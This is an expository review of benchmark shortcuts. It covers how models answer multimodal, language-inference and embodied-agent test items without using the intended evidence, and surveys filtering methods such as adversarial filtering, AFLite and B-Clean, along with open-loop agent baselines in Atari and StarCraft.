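*NEPOOC-M* (Khatiwada, 2026) did the former with a benchmark about misleading captions in Nepali and English. It contains 545 images from real cases of misinformation, each with one accurate and one misleading caption, and a model has to tell whether a given caption is accurate or misleading. In principle, this requires comparing the caption with the image.

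A retrained ablation showed no benefit from the images. A language model trained only on the captions reached an F1 score of 94.65, and the best model trained on both captions and images reached 94.56. Khatiwada then gave the trained multimodal model the wrong images, and later plain black ones. In each of five training runs, at most 1 of its 228 predictions changed. So the model made almost no use of the image, which the similar scores alone could not have shown.

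The main cue was punctuation. A full stop or its Nepali equivalent ends 97.8% of the accurate captions and 10.8% of the misleading ones. A simple classifier using only punctuation and similar features of style scored 92.5.

Every image appears with both labels, so a model that sees only the image can't beat chance, just as the premise alone reveals nothing about the label in SNLI. But the design has no similar safeguard against guessing from the caption alone, which is the one needed here. VQA v2 did the reverse, pairing each question with two pictures so that the question alone would reveal less about the answer.

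When Khatiwada removed the punctuation and retrained the models, the text-only model scored 73.9 and the multimodal one 72.6, a difference well within the margin of error. The images still didn't help, even though the easiest shortcut was gone. The 754 training examples may have been too few for the model to learn how to compare an image with a caption. Many of the misleading captions also describe invented events, and recognizing them as false requires facts that neither the image nor the caption contains.

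### Looking for mirages inside the model

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) examined whether a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, reveal mirage behavior when the image is present.

To get examples of such behavior, they first gave two open-weight models, Ovis2.5 with 2 billion parameters and a Qwen3 model with 32 billion, questions from VQA-RAD, MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA, with and without the images. If a model gave the same answer in similar words both times, they labeled its answer with the image as mirage-like. If its response without the image was that it was unsure or couldn't answer, they labeled its answer with the image as not mirage-like. They had to drop a third model from the main results because its responses so rarely acknowledged that an image was missing.

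The topic of a question could reveal the label, so they had another model reword each question four times. They then collected pairs with the same image and nearly the same question, in which one wording led to a mirage-like answer and the other did not. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the label from activations recorded with the image present. These activations come from the residual stream, the main channel that carries information from layer to layer. The table shows the probes' accuracy on the pairs, where guessing gives 50%.

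| Model and probe | VQA-RAD | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5, single answer | 75.0% | 65.0% | 68.0% |
| Ovis2.5, difference within a pair | 97.4% | 90.8% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3, single answer | 72.0% | 57.8% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3, difference within a pair | 96.0% | 79.4% | 76.2% |

The activations contain information about the label beyond the wording of the replies, since probes that used differences within a pair did better than a classifier given only the wording. But those probes have an easier task than a monitoring system would, because in practice nobody has a second version of the question that is known to produce the opposite behavior. On a single answer from the larger model, the probe was only slightly better than guessing on two of the three benchmarks.

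It is also unclear what the probes detect. A model that reads an X-ray correctly, but would have guessed the same answer without it, gets the mirage-like label even though it used the image. The probes may therefore detect whether the model would have answered without the image, rather than whether it ignored the image. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that the label is only a proxy.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In the first, the model answers from patterns in the text without representing an image. In the second, it internally represents visual details that aren't there and answers from those. The probes worked best on VQA-RAD, where the questions give little context and usually call for a specific visual detail, and they take this as a sign of the second kind. They present the distinction as a hypothesis and leave causal tests to later work. If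 the hypothesis is right, rewriting questions to remove textual cues would reduce only the first kind.

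## Using the test to remove items from a benchmark

If a model answers an item correctly without the evidence, test makers can delete the item. They have done this since at least 2018, first with small classifiers and later with large language models. Deletion requires a decision about each item, and these decisions are much less reliable than a score for the whole dataset. A filter also misses shortcuts that its own models can't use.

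### Replacing wrong answers until classifiers fail

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) has 113,000 questions about what happens next in a video. Each question gives a caption and the start of the next caption, and a model has to pick the right ending from four. In one question, a woman takes a seat at a piano on stage, and the right ending is that she "nervously sets her fingers on the keys."

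People who write wrong answers leave cues, as the SNLI workers did, so the researchers had a language model write them instead, 1,023 for each caption. They then chose among these endings with a loop that they call adversarial filtering:

1. Split the questions at random into a training part (80%) and a test part (20%).
2. Train classifiers on the training part to tell real endings from generated ones.
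3. In the test part, find wrong endings that the classifiers rate below the real one, and replace some of them with generated endings that the classifiers rate higher.
4. Repeat with a new split until the classifiers stop getting worse.

The classifiers used only stylistic features, such as length, common words and how predictable the text was to a language model. Their accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Crowd workers then checked the questions and removed gibberish, along with any generated endings that seemed better than the real one.

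The finished dataset still contained cues. The best ending-only model scored about 43% and the best full-input model 59.2%, so the retained share was already just over one half. Zellers and colleagues warned that subtle artifacts probably remained.

BERT soon scored over 86% on SWAG, close to the human score of 88%. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) trained it on altered versions of the questions to find out why. BERT scored 86.7% with the caption and 74.8% with only the endings, a retained share of 0.81. When the words within each ending were also shuffled, it still scored 60.4%, slightly above the best earlier model's score on the intact questions.

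Running the loop again with BERT as the classifier did not repair SWAG. BERT's accuracy settled at about 75% because it could distinguish nearly all the endings from SWAG's language model from human writing, so the loop could only replace one detectable ending with another. With endings from a better language model, OpenAI's GPT, accuracy fell below 30%.

The researchers therefore built HellaSwag by using GPT to write the wrong endings and BERT to filter them. People scored 95.6% on it and BERT scored 47.3%. But the filtering again gave only temporary protection, since the small model that Chandak and colleagues trained in 2025 scored 87% from the endings alone.

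### Deleting whole items

AFLite, a later method, deletes items instead of rewriting their wrong answers, so researchers can apply it to an existing dataset. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, start by training a model on a tenth of the data, which they then set aside. This model turns every remaining item into a list of numbers. Next, they split the items at random many times. In each split, a simple linear classifier trains on one part and predicts the labels of the other. An item's predictability score is

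$$\tilde{p}(i) = \frac{\text{correct predictions for item } i}{\text{all predictions for item } i}$$

AFLite deletes the items with the highest scores, provided they exceed a threshold, and starts another round with the rest. It stops when too few items exceed the threshold or when the dataset reaches a minimum size.

On SNLI, the strictest version kept 92,000 of 550,000 training items. The table gives accuracy on the full dataset, with a random training sample of 92,000 items, and after filtering.

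| | Full SNLI | Random sample | After AFLite |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, both sentences | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

The random sample shows that the loss of training data explains little of the drop. But if chance is still one third after filtering, the retained share fell only from 0.65 to 0.52. AFLite lowered the full-input score almost as sharply as the hypothesis-only score because its lists of numbers came from a model that had read both sentences. It therefore deletes items that are easy for that model, including those that are easy for good reasons. The 10-point drop in people's scores also suggests this, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the method may remove genuinely easy examples.

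Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested how such filtering affects comparisons between models. They filtered the evaluation sets of four datasets, including SNLI and MultiNLI, with each of 18 models in turn, and ranked all 18 on the remaining examples.

Stronger filters made the sets harder for nearly everyone. Most models scored 80 to 90% on the full MultiNLI set, but none exceeded 45% after the strongest model had filtered it. With scores so close together, a few items could change the order, and the rankings varied with the choice of filter. A model usually fell several places when it had done the filtering itself, and no model ever rose. (This penalty need not cost a strong model first place, since BERT was still the best model on HellaSwag.)

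For SNLI and MultiNLI, the stronger the filter, the lower the agreement among the five people who had labeled each remaining item. Agreement was high on the items deleted in the first round, whichever model did the filtering. Phang and colleagues can't tell whether the contested items are hard, ambiguous or mislabeled. They advise against measuring a filtered dataset's difficulty with the model that filtered it.

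### Language models as filters

AFLite's classifiers need training data, which many newer benchmarks lack. The makers of these benchmarks instead query existing language models and delete the items that enough of the models answer correctly without the evidence.

To build MMStar, *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* tested eight language models on questions from existing image benchmarks without the pictures. The researchers dropped any item that more than two models answered correctly. People then reviewed the rest and selected 1,500 items. Brown and colleagues' retraining showed that some learnable patterns remained.

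*MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) applied a stricter definition of answerable to MMMU. Four open-weight language models answered each question ten times without the image, and had to answer even if they said they needed the image. A question counted as answerable by a model if the model was right more than five times, and the researchers excluded questions that at least three of the four models could answer. One question that Llama 3 70B could answer asks which group gave the Grange, a figure in a cartoon, its strongest support. The model identified the Grange as a farmers' organization and chose "Western farmers."

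The researchers drew 60 questions for each of 30 subjects from those that passed. Experts then dropped another 70 that had no clear connection to their images, which left 1,730. The researchers also raised the number of options from four to as many as ten, with help from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and this lowered GPT-4o's accuracy with images from 64.7% to 54.0%.

Yet in tests by Asadi and colleagues, three models from 2025 (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro) correctly answered 45 to 50% of the 1,730 questions without seeing the images. The tests used the version with four options, so the scores don't measure how well the extra options work, but they show how quickly the deletion step became outdated. The newer models know more than the four that did the filtering, and the questions had been public for about a year. The rule was also lenient, since it kept a question even if two of the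 four models could answer it.

### Deleting everything that any candidate answers

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, which filters a benchmark with the same models that it will compare:

1. Run every candidate model on the benchmark without images and without mentioning that they are missing.
2. Delete each item that at least one candidate answered correctly.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the deleted items and any available training set, and delete what it can answer too.
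4. Test all the candidates on the remaining items, with images.

They tried this with the three models from 2025 on three benchmarks, skipping the optional step. The table shows accuracy with images before and after the cleaning.

| Benchmark | Items kept | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 81.0% → 72.8% | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 77.8% → 52.3% | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% |
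| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 68.8% → 23.2% | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM after cleaning. Asadi and colleagues take this as a sign that answers found without the image had inflated the original rankings. But the new order is uncertain, because Gemini 2.5 Pro leads by only about 5 questions on the cleaned MMMU-Pro, and GPT-5.1 by only about 10 on the cleaned MedXpertQA-MM. More notably, GPT-5.1 lost the entire 8-point lead it had on the full MMMU-Pro.

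Gemini 2.5 Pro's unchanged score on MMMU-Pro is odd because it implies that the model got about 68% of the deleted questions right with their images, only slightly more than the 66% it got right without them. The scores with and without images may not come from exactly the same version of the test.

Asadi and colleagues caution that B-Clean may leave some compromised questions in place, and that the cleaned scores are good only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

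### How many deletions are luck

B-Clean treats every correct answer without the image as a sign that the question is compromised, but some of those answers are lucky guesses. The Mirage study doesn't estimate how many, but simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate.

Suppose the text contains no cues at all, and three models guess independently. An item stays only if all three guess wrong, so the share deleted is

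$$1 - 0.8^3 \approx 49\% \text{ with five options}, \qquad 1 - 0.75^3 \approx 58\% \text{ with four}$$

B-Clean would therefore delete about half of a flawless benchmark. With ten candidate models and four answer options, it would delete 94%. Real models often choose the same wrong answer, which lowers these figures, but the method still deletes more items when more models are compared.

The next table compares the actual results with two calculations. The first assumes that the models only guess. The second uses each model's actual accuracy without images but assumes that the three models' correct answers are statistically independent.

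| Benchmark | Options | Deleted | Deleted if all three only guess | Kept | Kept if successes are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 5 | 77% | 49% | 240 | 219 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 5 | 74% | 49% | 514 | 354 |
| MMMU-Pro | 4 | 75% | 58% | 428 | 251 |

If a fixed group of leaky questions explained the models' success without the image, the models would tend to succeed on the same ones, and B-Clean would keep many more items than the number predicted in the last column. It did on MMMU-Pro, but on MicroVQA it kept only 21 more, so the three models showed little tendency to succeed on the same questions. Much of their success on MicroVQA must have come from luck or from knowledge and cues that only one of them used.

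For a single model, the same know-or-guess assumption as for Chandak and colleagues' MMLU score gives an estimate. If a model scores 50% with four options and knows a share $k$ of the answers without the evidence, then

$$k + \frac{1-k}{4} = 0.5, \qquad \text{so } k = \frac{1}{3}$$

It guesses on the other two thirds and gets a quarter of those right, which is one sixth of all the items. One sixth is a third of the 50% it got right. So a third of the items that a filter would delete on this model's evidence are ones it can't actually answer. More generally, for accuracy $a$ and $m$ options, the lucky share of the correct answers is

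$$\frac{1-a}{a(m-1)}$$

This share grows as accuracy falls. Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without images, so by this formula more than half of its correct answers were lucky guesses. The formula assumes that a model that doesn't know the answer picks all options equally often. A model will guess correctly more often than this if it can rule out some options, and less often if it favors a plausible wrong one.

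The rule for combining models matters as much as the models themselves. These are the chances that each filter deletes a four-option item with no cues, if models guess independently of each other:

| Filter | Chance of deletion |
|---|---|
| MMStar: more than 2 of 8 models right | 32% |
| MMMU-Pro: 3 of 4 models right in most of 10 runs, new guess each run | 0.003% |
| MMMU-Pro: same rule, but each model repeats its first guess | 5% |
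| B-Clean: any of 3 models right | 58% |

MMStar still had enough questions after removals because it drew on several large benchmarks. B-Clean starts from a single benchmark. It left 240 questions in MicroVQA, so scores near 20% have a margin of error of about ±5 percentage points.

### Items that mislead, and items with wrong answers

When given the images, GPT-5.1 correctly answered roughly 75% of the deleted MicroVQA questions and 15.4% of the remaining ones. If the deletions were purely random, these scores would be about the same. Lucky guesses therefore don't explain why accuracy fell after the deletions, although they do make the benchmark smaller.

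Guessing on five-option questions should score 20%, so GPT-5.1 was below chance even with the images. It got 37 questions right, where guessing would average 48. A guesser would do that badly about 4% of the time, and this was the lowest of three scores, so the result alone could be noise. But the other two models were hardly above chance, although all three had scored over 60% on the full benchmark.

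One explanation is that filtering changes what the chance level means. A model that ignores every image and always gives the same answer to the same question would score exactly zero after filtering, because B-Clean deletes all the questions it gets right. Real models lie between that case and full use of the image. When the text favors a wrong option, a model may choose it both with and without the image, and B-Clean keeps such questions. ANLI shows the same effect. Its writers wrote the examples in the second and third rounds to make RoBERTa fail, and Phang and colleagues found that RoBERTa-large scored well below chance on both rounds.

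Some of the remaining questions may also have wrong answer keys. A model that works out the true answer to such a question gets no credit with or without the image, so the question stays. If 3% of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions, or 31, had wrong keys that no model ever matched, they would all remain and make up 13% of the 240. Phang and colleagues found low agreement among the labels of filtered items, which makes this a real concern, though nobody has shown that it happened in MicroVQA.

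Finally, the remaining questions may be harder. Any of these explanations would fit the low scores on the cleaned MicroVQA, but so would the models being unable to read microscope images. To tell which explanation is right, experts would have to answer the 240 questions with the images and check the answer keys. If the experts did well, the problem would be with the models.

### Repeated runs with shuffled options

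The easiest protection against lucky guesses is to ask each question several times, as Yue and colleagues did, and to shuffle the options each time. Without shuffling, a model that favors the letter B can get an item right in every run just because the answer is B. If a filter counts a four-option item as answerable only when a model gets it right in at least four of five shuffled runs, a model that guesses at random passes 1.6% of the time. With this rule and three models, B-Clean would delete less than 5% of the items in a flawless benchmark, instead of 58%.

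Repetition can't remove every kind of luck. A model that always picks the longest option will pick the same one in every order, and sometimes it will be right. If the longest option is right more often than chance across the dataset, length is an artifact. Otherwise, the model is getting those items right by luck on every run. Repeated runs also don't help with misleading text or wrong answer keys, because they only make the filter's choice of which items to keep more consistent.

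### Comparing four versions of each item

*Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, October 2026) uses more information about each item. It tests 14 vision-language models on every item under four conditions: with the full item, with the image but no question, with the question but no image, and with only the answer options. The last condition measures how well a model can do from guessing and the options alone.

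Zhang and colleagues fit these answers with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions together. The chance that model $i$ answers item $j$ correctly under condition $c$ is

$$P_{ijc} = \sigma\big(\phi(c)^{\top}(\mathbf{a}_j \odot \boldsymbol{\theta}_i - \mathbf{b}_j)\big), \qquad \phi(c) = (1,\ c_v,\ c_t,\ c_v c_t)$$

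Here $c_v$ is 1 if the model gets the image and 0 otherwise, and $c_t$ is the same for the question. Each model has four abilities $\boldsymbol{\theta}_i$: a basic one, one for images, one for text and one for combining them. The item's $\mathbf{a}_j$ indicates how much each ability matters, and $\mathbf{b}_j$ how difficult each part is. Only the basic part counts if the model gets just the options, while all four count if it gets the full input, and $\sigma$ turns their sum into a probability.

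From the fitted equation, Zhang and colleagues calculate how a model of average ability would do with only the options ($p_0$), with the image ($p_v$), with the question ($p_t$) and with both ($p_{vt}$). The item gets the label with the highest score:

| Label | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant | $\min(p_v, p_t) - p_0$ | What is the capital of Wyoming? (The map highlights Wyoming.) |
| Visual-dominant | $p_v - \max(p_t, p_0)$ | Is this object colorful or sticky? (The picture shows a bright kite.) |
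| Textual-dominant | $p_t - \max(p_v, p_0)$ | What color is the sidewalk? |
| Synergistic | $p_{vt} - \max(p_v, p_t)$ | What color is the chair next to the blue couch? |

If an item had probabilities of 0.25, 0.30, 0.80 and 0.85, in the order above, its highest score would be 0.50, in the textual-dominant category, and the image would add almost nothing. A designer who wants questions that need the image would keep the visual-dominant and synergistic items and review the others.

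The method, called SRCoD, also uses a separate estimate of how the information about the answer is divided between image and text. Fitting moves each item's label toward this estimate, and moves it further when the estimate is clear-cut. This is meant to make the labels depend less on the particular 14 models, because a model that can't read charts, for example, will fail a chart question under every condition, whatever the question requires.

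To check the labels, Zhang and colleagues had people answer 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks. Five people saw each item without the question and five without the image, and a version counted as sufficient if at least three of the five got it right. The table shows how often each method gave the same label as the people.

| Method | ScienceQA | MMMU | SEED-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
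| Random label | 25.1% | 24.9% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Differences in raw accuracy | 35.3% | 50.3% | 38.8% | 41.5% |
| M3IRT (model answers only) | 57.0% | 48.6% | 61.8% | 55.8% |
| SRCoD | 60.7% | 54.8% | 68.5% | 61.3% |

SRCoD beats M3IRT, the best earlier method, by a statistically significant margin on each benchmark, but it still disagrees with the people on almost 4 items in 10. Agreement must be higher on the simpler decision of whether to keep an item, because some mistakes confuse redundant with textual-dominant, or visual-dominant with synergistic, and these don't change that decision.

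Luck also affects the human labels. If five people guess among four options, there is about a 10% chance that at least three of them are right. An item that needs both the image and the question therefore has about a 20% chance of being mislabeled. That chance rises to 75% for ScienceQA questions with only two options, such as the kite example. Errors in the reference labels may therefore explain part of the disagreement. Models may also have knowledge that people lack, so a person can need the image for an item that a model can answer without it.

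A second check doesn't use human labels. Zhang and colleagues left all the Qwen models out of the fitting, labeled the items with the remaining models, and then checked whether the Qwen models behaved as the labels predicted. They repeated this with the Ministral models. Both families matched the predictions on two benchmarks. On synergistic items, for example, they were 11 to 23 points more accurate with the image and the question together than with the better of the two alone. The labels therefore carry over to unfamiliar models on average, but a decision about a single item requires stronger evidence.

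SRCoD keeps the options in their original order and has so far been used only on multiple-choice questions about images. It also requires every model's answers under all four conditions, which takes more computation than B-Clean's single run without images. At its present accuracy, it is better suited to choosing items for human review than to deleting them automatically.

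## Simulated environments: acting without observations

An agent in a simulated house or video game gets new evidence at every step by observing its surroundings, while a model that answers questions about a passage gets all its evidence at once. The agent often has an instruction or question in addition to its observations, and researchers can ablate either input by training the agent with zeros in its place. A more severe ablation leaves the agent with only the number of steps taken so far. Its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, is then open-loop, meaning it plays back a fixed sequence of actions, whereas a closed-loop policy reacts to what the agent observes.

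Agents also get information that few people would think of as evidence, such as a list of the actions currently possible. Some of the experiments below kept that list, so their blind agents could still tell, for instance, when a wall blocked them.

### Questions about an unseen house

In Embodied Question Answering (EQA), an agent starts at a random place in a simulated house and gets a question such as "What color is the car?" It has to find the car using only a camera and then answer. In *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA*, Anand, Belilovsky and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on only the words of the questions. The table compares its accuracy with that of PACMAN and NMC, two agents that explore the house from three starting distances.

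| | 10 actions away | 30 actions away | 50 actions away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer overall | 17.2% | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| Commonest training answer to the same question | 48.5% | 48.5% | 48.5% |
| Question-only classifier | 50.3% | 50.3% | 50.3% |
| PACMAN | 50.2% | 42.3% | 40.8% |
| NMC | 53.6% | 46.2% | 44.3% |

At the shortest distance, the agent starts about a meter from the object and can often see it without moving. From farther away, both agents did worse than the classifier that saw nothing.

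EQA's test houses are new, but 927 of its 933 test questions, which a program wrote from templates, also appear in the training set. EQA excludes questions whose answers have a normalized entropy below 0.5, a lenient threshold. If the measure is entropy divided by its maximum, a question with two possible answers stays in even when one of them is right 88% of the time. As in the first VQA dataset, a blind model could learn which answer usually goes with each question.

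Better navigation alone would not have helped much. When Anand and colleagues gave a model the last five images from the shortest path to the object, it scored 56.5%, about 6 points more than the blind classifier. Measured against that score, the classifier's retained share is 0.84.

Wu, Jiang and Yang (2019), in *Revisiting EmbodiedQA*, object that the blind classifier does only half of the task, because it answers the question without navigating to the object. They want researchers to report how much closer the agent gets to the object as well as how often it answers correctly. Starting 50 actions, or about 11 meters, from the object, PACMAN got 1.5 meters closer and their own agent got 2.4 meters closer. They assign the blind model the result of random navigation, which ends 0.4 meters farther from the object than it started.

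This second score identifies a model that never looks for the object, but it doesn't show that the other agents answer from what they see. After getting 2.4 meters closer, Wu and colleagues' agent was still almost 9 meters from the object on average, and its 47.3% accuracy was below the blind classifier's. Many of its right answers probably came from the question too. Wu and colleagues show one such case, in which PACMAN answers correctly while far from the object.

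### Removing one input at a time

Thomason and colleagues tested navigation separately. They trained some agents with only their own previous action as input, some with either images or language added, and some with both added. One of the three tasks was Room-to-Room, where an agent follows a written route through photographs of real homes. The other two were THOR-Nav and the navigation part of EQA, where an agent has to find the object mentioned in a question. In THOR-Nav, that object is a fridge, garbage can or microwave.

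The Room-to-Room experiments used two training methods. With teacher forcing, the agent follows the correct route during training whatever action it predicts, so it never sees anything off that route. With student forcing, it carries out actions sampled from its own predictions and learns at each step which action would have put it on the shortest path to the goal. The table gives success rates in houses from the training set and in new ones.

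| Inputs besides the previous action | Teacher forcing, familiar houses | Teacher forcing, new houses | Student forcing, familiar houses | Student forcing, new houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images and language | 27.1% | 19.6% | 38.6% | 21.8% |
| Language | 23.0% | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| Images | 21.2% | 16.6% | 30.6% | 13.3% |
| Neither | 18.5% | 17.1% | 4.1% | 3.2% |

With teacher forcing, the language-only agent beat the full-input agent in new houses. This kind of training failed to teach the full-input agent to use images in unfamiliar houses, or even to ignore them, which would have let it do just as well as the language-only agent. With student forcing, the language-only agent scored 7.9 points lower than the full-input agent and fell below the 16.3% scored by a baseline that walks up to five steps in a random direction. If that baseline counts as chance, the retained share is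 1.76 with teacher forcing and −0.44 with student forcing, so the retained share is useless here.

A fairer comparison gives each agent the training that suits it best. In familiar houses, the full-input agent then leads by 38.6% to 23.0%, so the images clearly help there. In new houses, the full-input agent scores 21.8% and the agent without images scores 22.1%. How well the full-input agent does therefore depends on how it was trained, but the benchmark looks less favorable because even the best agent with images gained no advantage from them in new houses.

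Even the agent with neither input slightly beat the random walk after training with teacher forcing. The routes have patterns that an agent can learn, such as rarely turning left just after turning right. All the agents were also given a list of the available actions. An agent without images that is told to "walk past the bar and turn right" can go forward until "forward" disappears from the list, then turn.

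On EQA, the agent given images but no question ended 4.11 meters from the object, slightly closer than the full-input agent, which ended 4.17 meters away. The full-input agent therefore made little use of the question when deciding where to go.

### Randomized rooms

The same study shows that careful construction can keep blind models near chance. Questions in IQUAD V1 are about whether an object is in a room, how many there are (zero to three), or whether one object is inside another. The rooms are randomly generated so that, for each kind of question, every answer is about equally common. Thomason and colleagues tested the answering step alone, giving the IQUAD model a map of all the objects and the EQA model images from the correct path.

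| | IQUAD V1 | EQA |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer | 41.7% | 19.8% |
| Language only | 41.7% | 48.8% |
| Images or map only | 43.5% | 44.2% |
| Full input | 88.3% | 64.0% |

The retained share for language alone is zero on IQUAD and 0.66 on EQA. The EQA model given no question did almost as well as the one given only the question, because the room and its most striking colors narrow down the possible answers.

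Randomizing the answers makes them harder to guess, but an agent can still sometimes reach the right object without seeing the question. In THOR-Nav, which uses a subset of IQUAD's questions, an agent given images but no question reached the right object 35.6% of the time in familiar rooms, compared with 77.7% for the agent given the full input. There are only three possible targets, so an agent that walks to any of them will often be right.

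### Worlds that always play out the same way

Randomness matters even more when the whole task is a sequence of actions. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, explain why. Suppose that a game always starts in the same state $s_0$, and that the next state depends only on the current state and the agents' joint action $\mathbf{a}_t$. If $\pi^*$ is an optimal policy with no randomness of its own, then

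$$\mathbf{a}_t = \pi^*(s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = T(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$$

Anyone who knows $s_0$, $\pi^*$ and $T$ can work out the first action, then the state it leads to, then the second action, and so on to the end of the game. A policy that plays back this list of actions gets the same result as $\pi^*$. Its only inputs are the time step and, with several agents, which agent it is controlling. Hiding part of the state from the agents doesn't affect the playback policy, because it doesn't take the state as input.

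Atari games gave an early demonstration of acting without observations. Most games in the Arcade Learning Environment, a standard benchmark for learning agents, are deterministic. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, a 2017 study, tests the Brute, an algorithm that records everything it has tried and repeats the best sequence so far, with occasional random changes. The study then adds "sticky actions," which create a 25% chance at each step that the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of using the new one. The table compares the Brute with DQN, a neural network that learns to play from the screen.

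| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky actions | DQN | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute beat DQN on two of the five games, and in an earlier study it beat the best learning method on 45 of 55. With sticky actions, the Brute's scores collapsed, while DQN scored about the same. Sticky actions therefore do what a good repair should, removing the shortcut without making the game much harder for an agent that watches the screen.

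A popular alternative was to start each game with a random number of idle steps. This defeats the simplest playback, but the game is still deterministic after that, and methods like the Brute still do well. *First return, then explore* (2020) reports that many papers were still using idle starts.

### StarCraft battles without looking

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) presents SMAC, a set of 14 battles in the game StarCraft II meant to test how agents cooperate when each sees only part of the situation. A separate agent controls each allied unit and sees only what is within a fixed distance, while the game's scripted program controls the enemy. Each battle always has the same armies and starting positions.

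Ellis and colleagues trained open-loop and closed-loop versions of two leading algorithms, MAPPO and QMIX. The closed-loop agents got the usual observations plus the time step, while the open-loop agents got only the time step and their own identity. Both versions could use the full state of the battle during training, as is normal for these algorithms, but not when choosing actions. They trained open-loop QMIX only on scenarios that open-loop MAPPO had not completely solved.

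| Open-loop result | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Indistinguishable from closed-loop (MAPPO) | 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z, bane_vs_bane |
| Good results with at least one algorithm, though often well below closed-loop | 8m_vs_9m, 27m_vs_30m, MMM2, 2c_vs_64zg |
| No good policy with either algorithm | 5m_vs_6m, 6h_vs_8z, 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor |

In 5m_vs_6m, five marines fight six, and in 2c_vs_64zg, two large walking machines fight 64 small creatures. On 2c_vs_64zg, open-loop MAPPO learned nothing but open-loop QMIX did well, so testing only MAPPO would have wrongly suggested that the task requires observations.

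The four failures don't prove that those scenarios require observations. The agents are outnumbered in each, and a winning sequence of actions may exist but be too hard to find by trial and error. By the argument above, such a sequence must exist if the scenario is deterministic and the agents can win it at all. Like a low hypothesis-only score, a failed open-loop policy is weak evidence that a task needs the withheld input.

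According to the study's appendix, the open-loop agents still received the list of available actions. In SMAC, an agent can attack an enemy only when that enemy is within shooting range, so the list reveals which enemies are close. An agent could therefore react to the situation with a rule such as "attack enemy 3 if possible, otherwise move forward," instead of following a fixed sequence. The successes still show that the agents could do without nearly everything SMAC lets them see, including the health of every unit, but they don't show how well a strictly open-loop policy would do.

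### Predicting the value of a battle from the clock

Ellis and colleagues also examined what QMIX had learned when given observations. QMIX estimates an action value, which is the future reward expected from the team's current actions. The researchers trained a second network to predict those values from recorded battles, with some or all of the observed features set to zero.

With every feature hidden, the second network could use only the time step. Its typical error was still below 12% of the average value in every scenario tested except 5m_vs_6m. In that scenario, the error was 14% with nothing hidden, and hiding every feature added 7 percentage points, the largest increase for any SMAC scenario.

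The low errors are good evidence that battles under a trained policy all unfold in much the same way, but weaker evidence that the agents don't need their observations. The value mostly reflects how much reward remains, which falls as the battle goes on, so elapsed time predicts it well. But choosing the right target may depend on a difference in value much smaller than 12%.

### Random armies and positions

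In SMACv2, Ellis and colleagues made each battle different by drawing each unit's type at random from three possibilities and placing the armies at random, either as mirror images of each other or with the allies surrounded. They also replaced the uniform sight and attack ranges with values close to those of the real game.

An open-loop agent based on MAPPO then failed to learn a good policy on any map, including those where closed-loop MAPPO and QMIX won often. These failures are much more convincing than the four on SMAC, because the closed-loop agents' wins show that those maps can be learned. Hiding all the features from the value-predicting network raised its error by at least 12 points on the five-unit maps, more than on any SMAC scenario.

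The fix randomizes the start of each battle but little of what follows, and idle starts in Atari had the same weakness. It works better here because there are far too many starting arrangements to memorize. But the open-loop agents could not see which armies they had, so the test leaves out the intermediate case of an agent that sees only the first observation and then acts without further ones. Such an agent could adapt its plan to the armies and positions, and nobody knows how well it would do.

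A task may require some observations without requiring agents to share them. To test whether sharing was needed, Ellis and colleagues added a variant in which, at the hardest setting, only the first agent to spot an enemy can see it. Hiding enemies from the other agents made little difference at first. The difference became clear after the researchers removed the list of available actions, which had been revealing the hidden enemies, and gave the team an extra unit. The open-loop agents on SMAC had also had access to this list.

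Later work suggests that the main version of SMACv2 still requires little of this. *GlobeDiff* (2026) cut the agents' sight range from 9 to 3, and MAPPO's performance fell by only 0.03. The available actions may have helped the agents here too, if some units could shoot farther than they could see.

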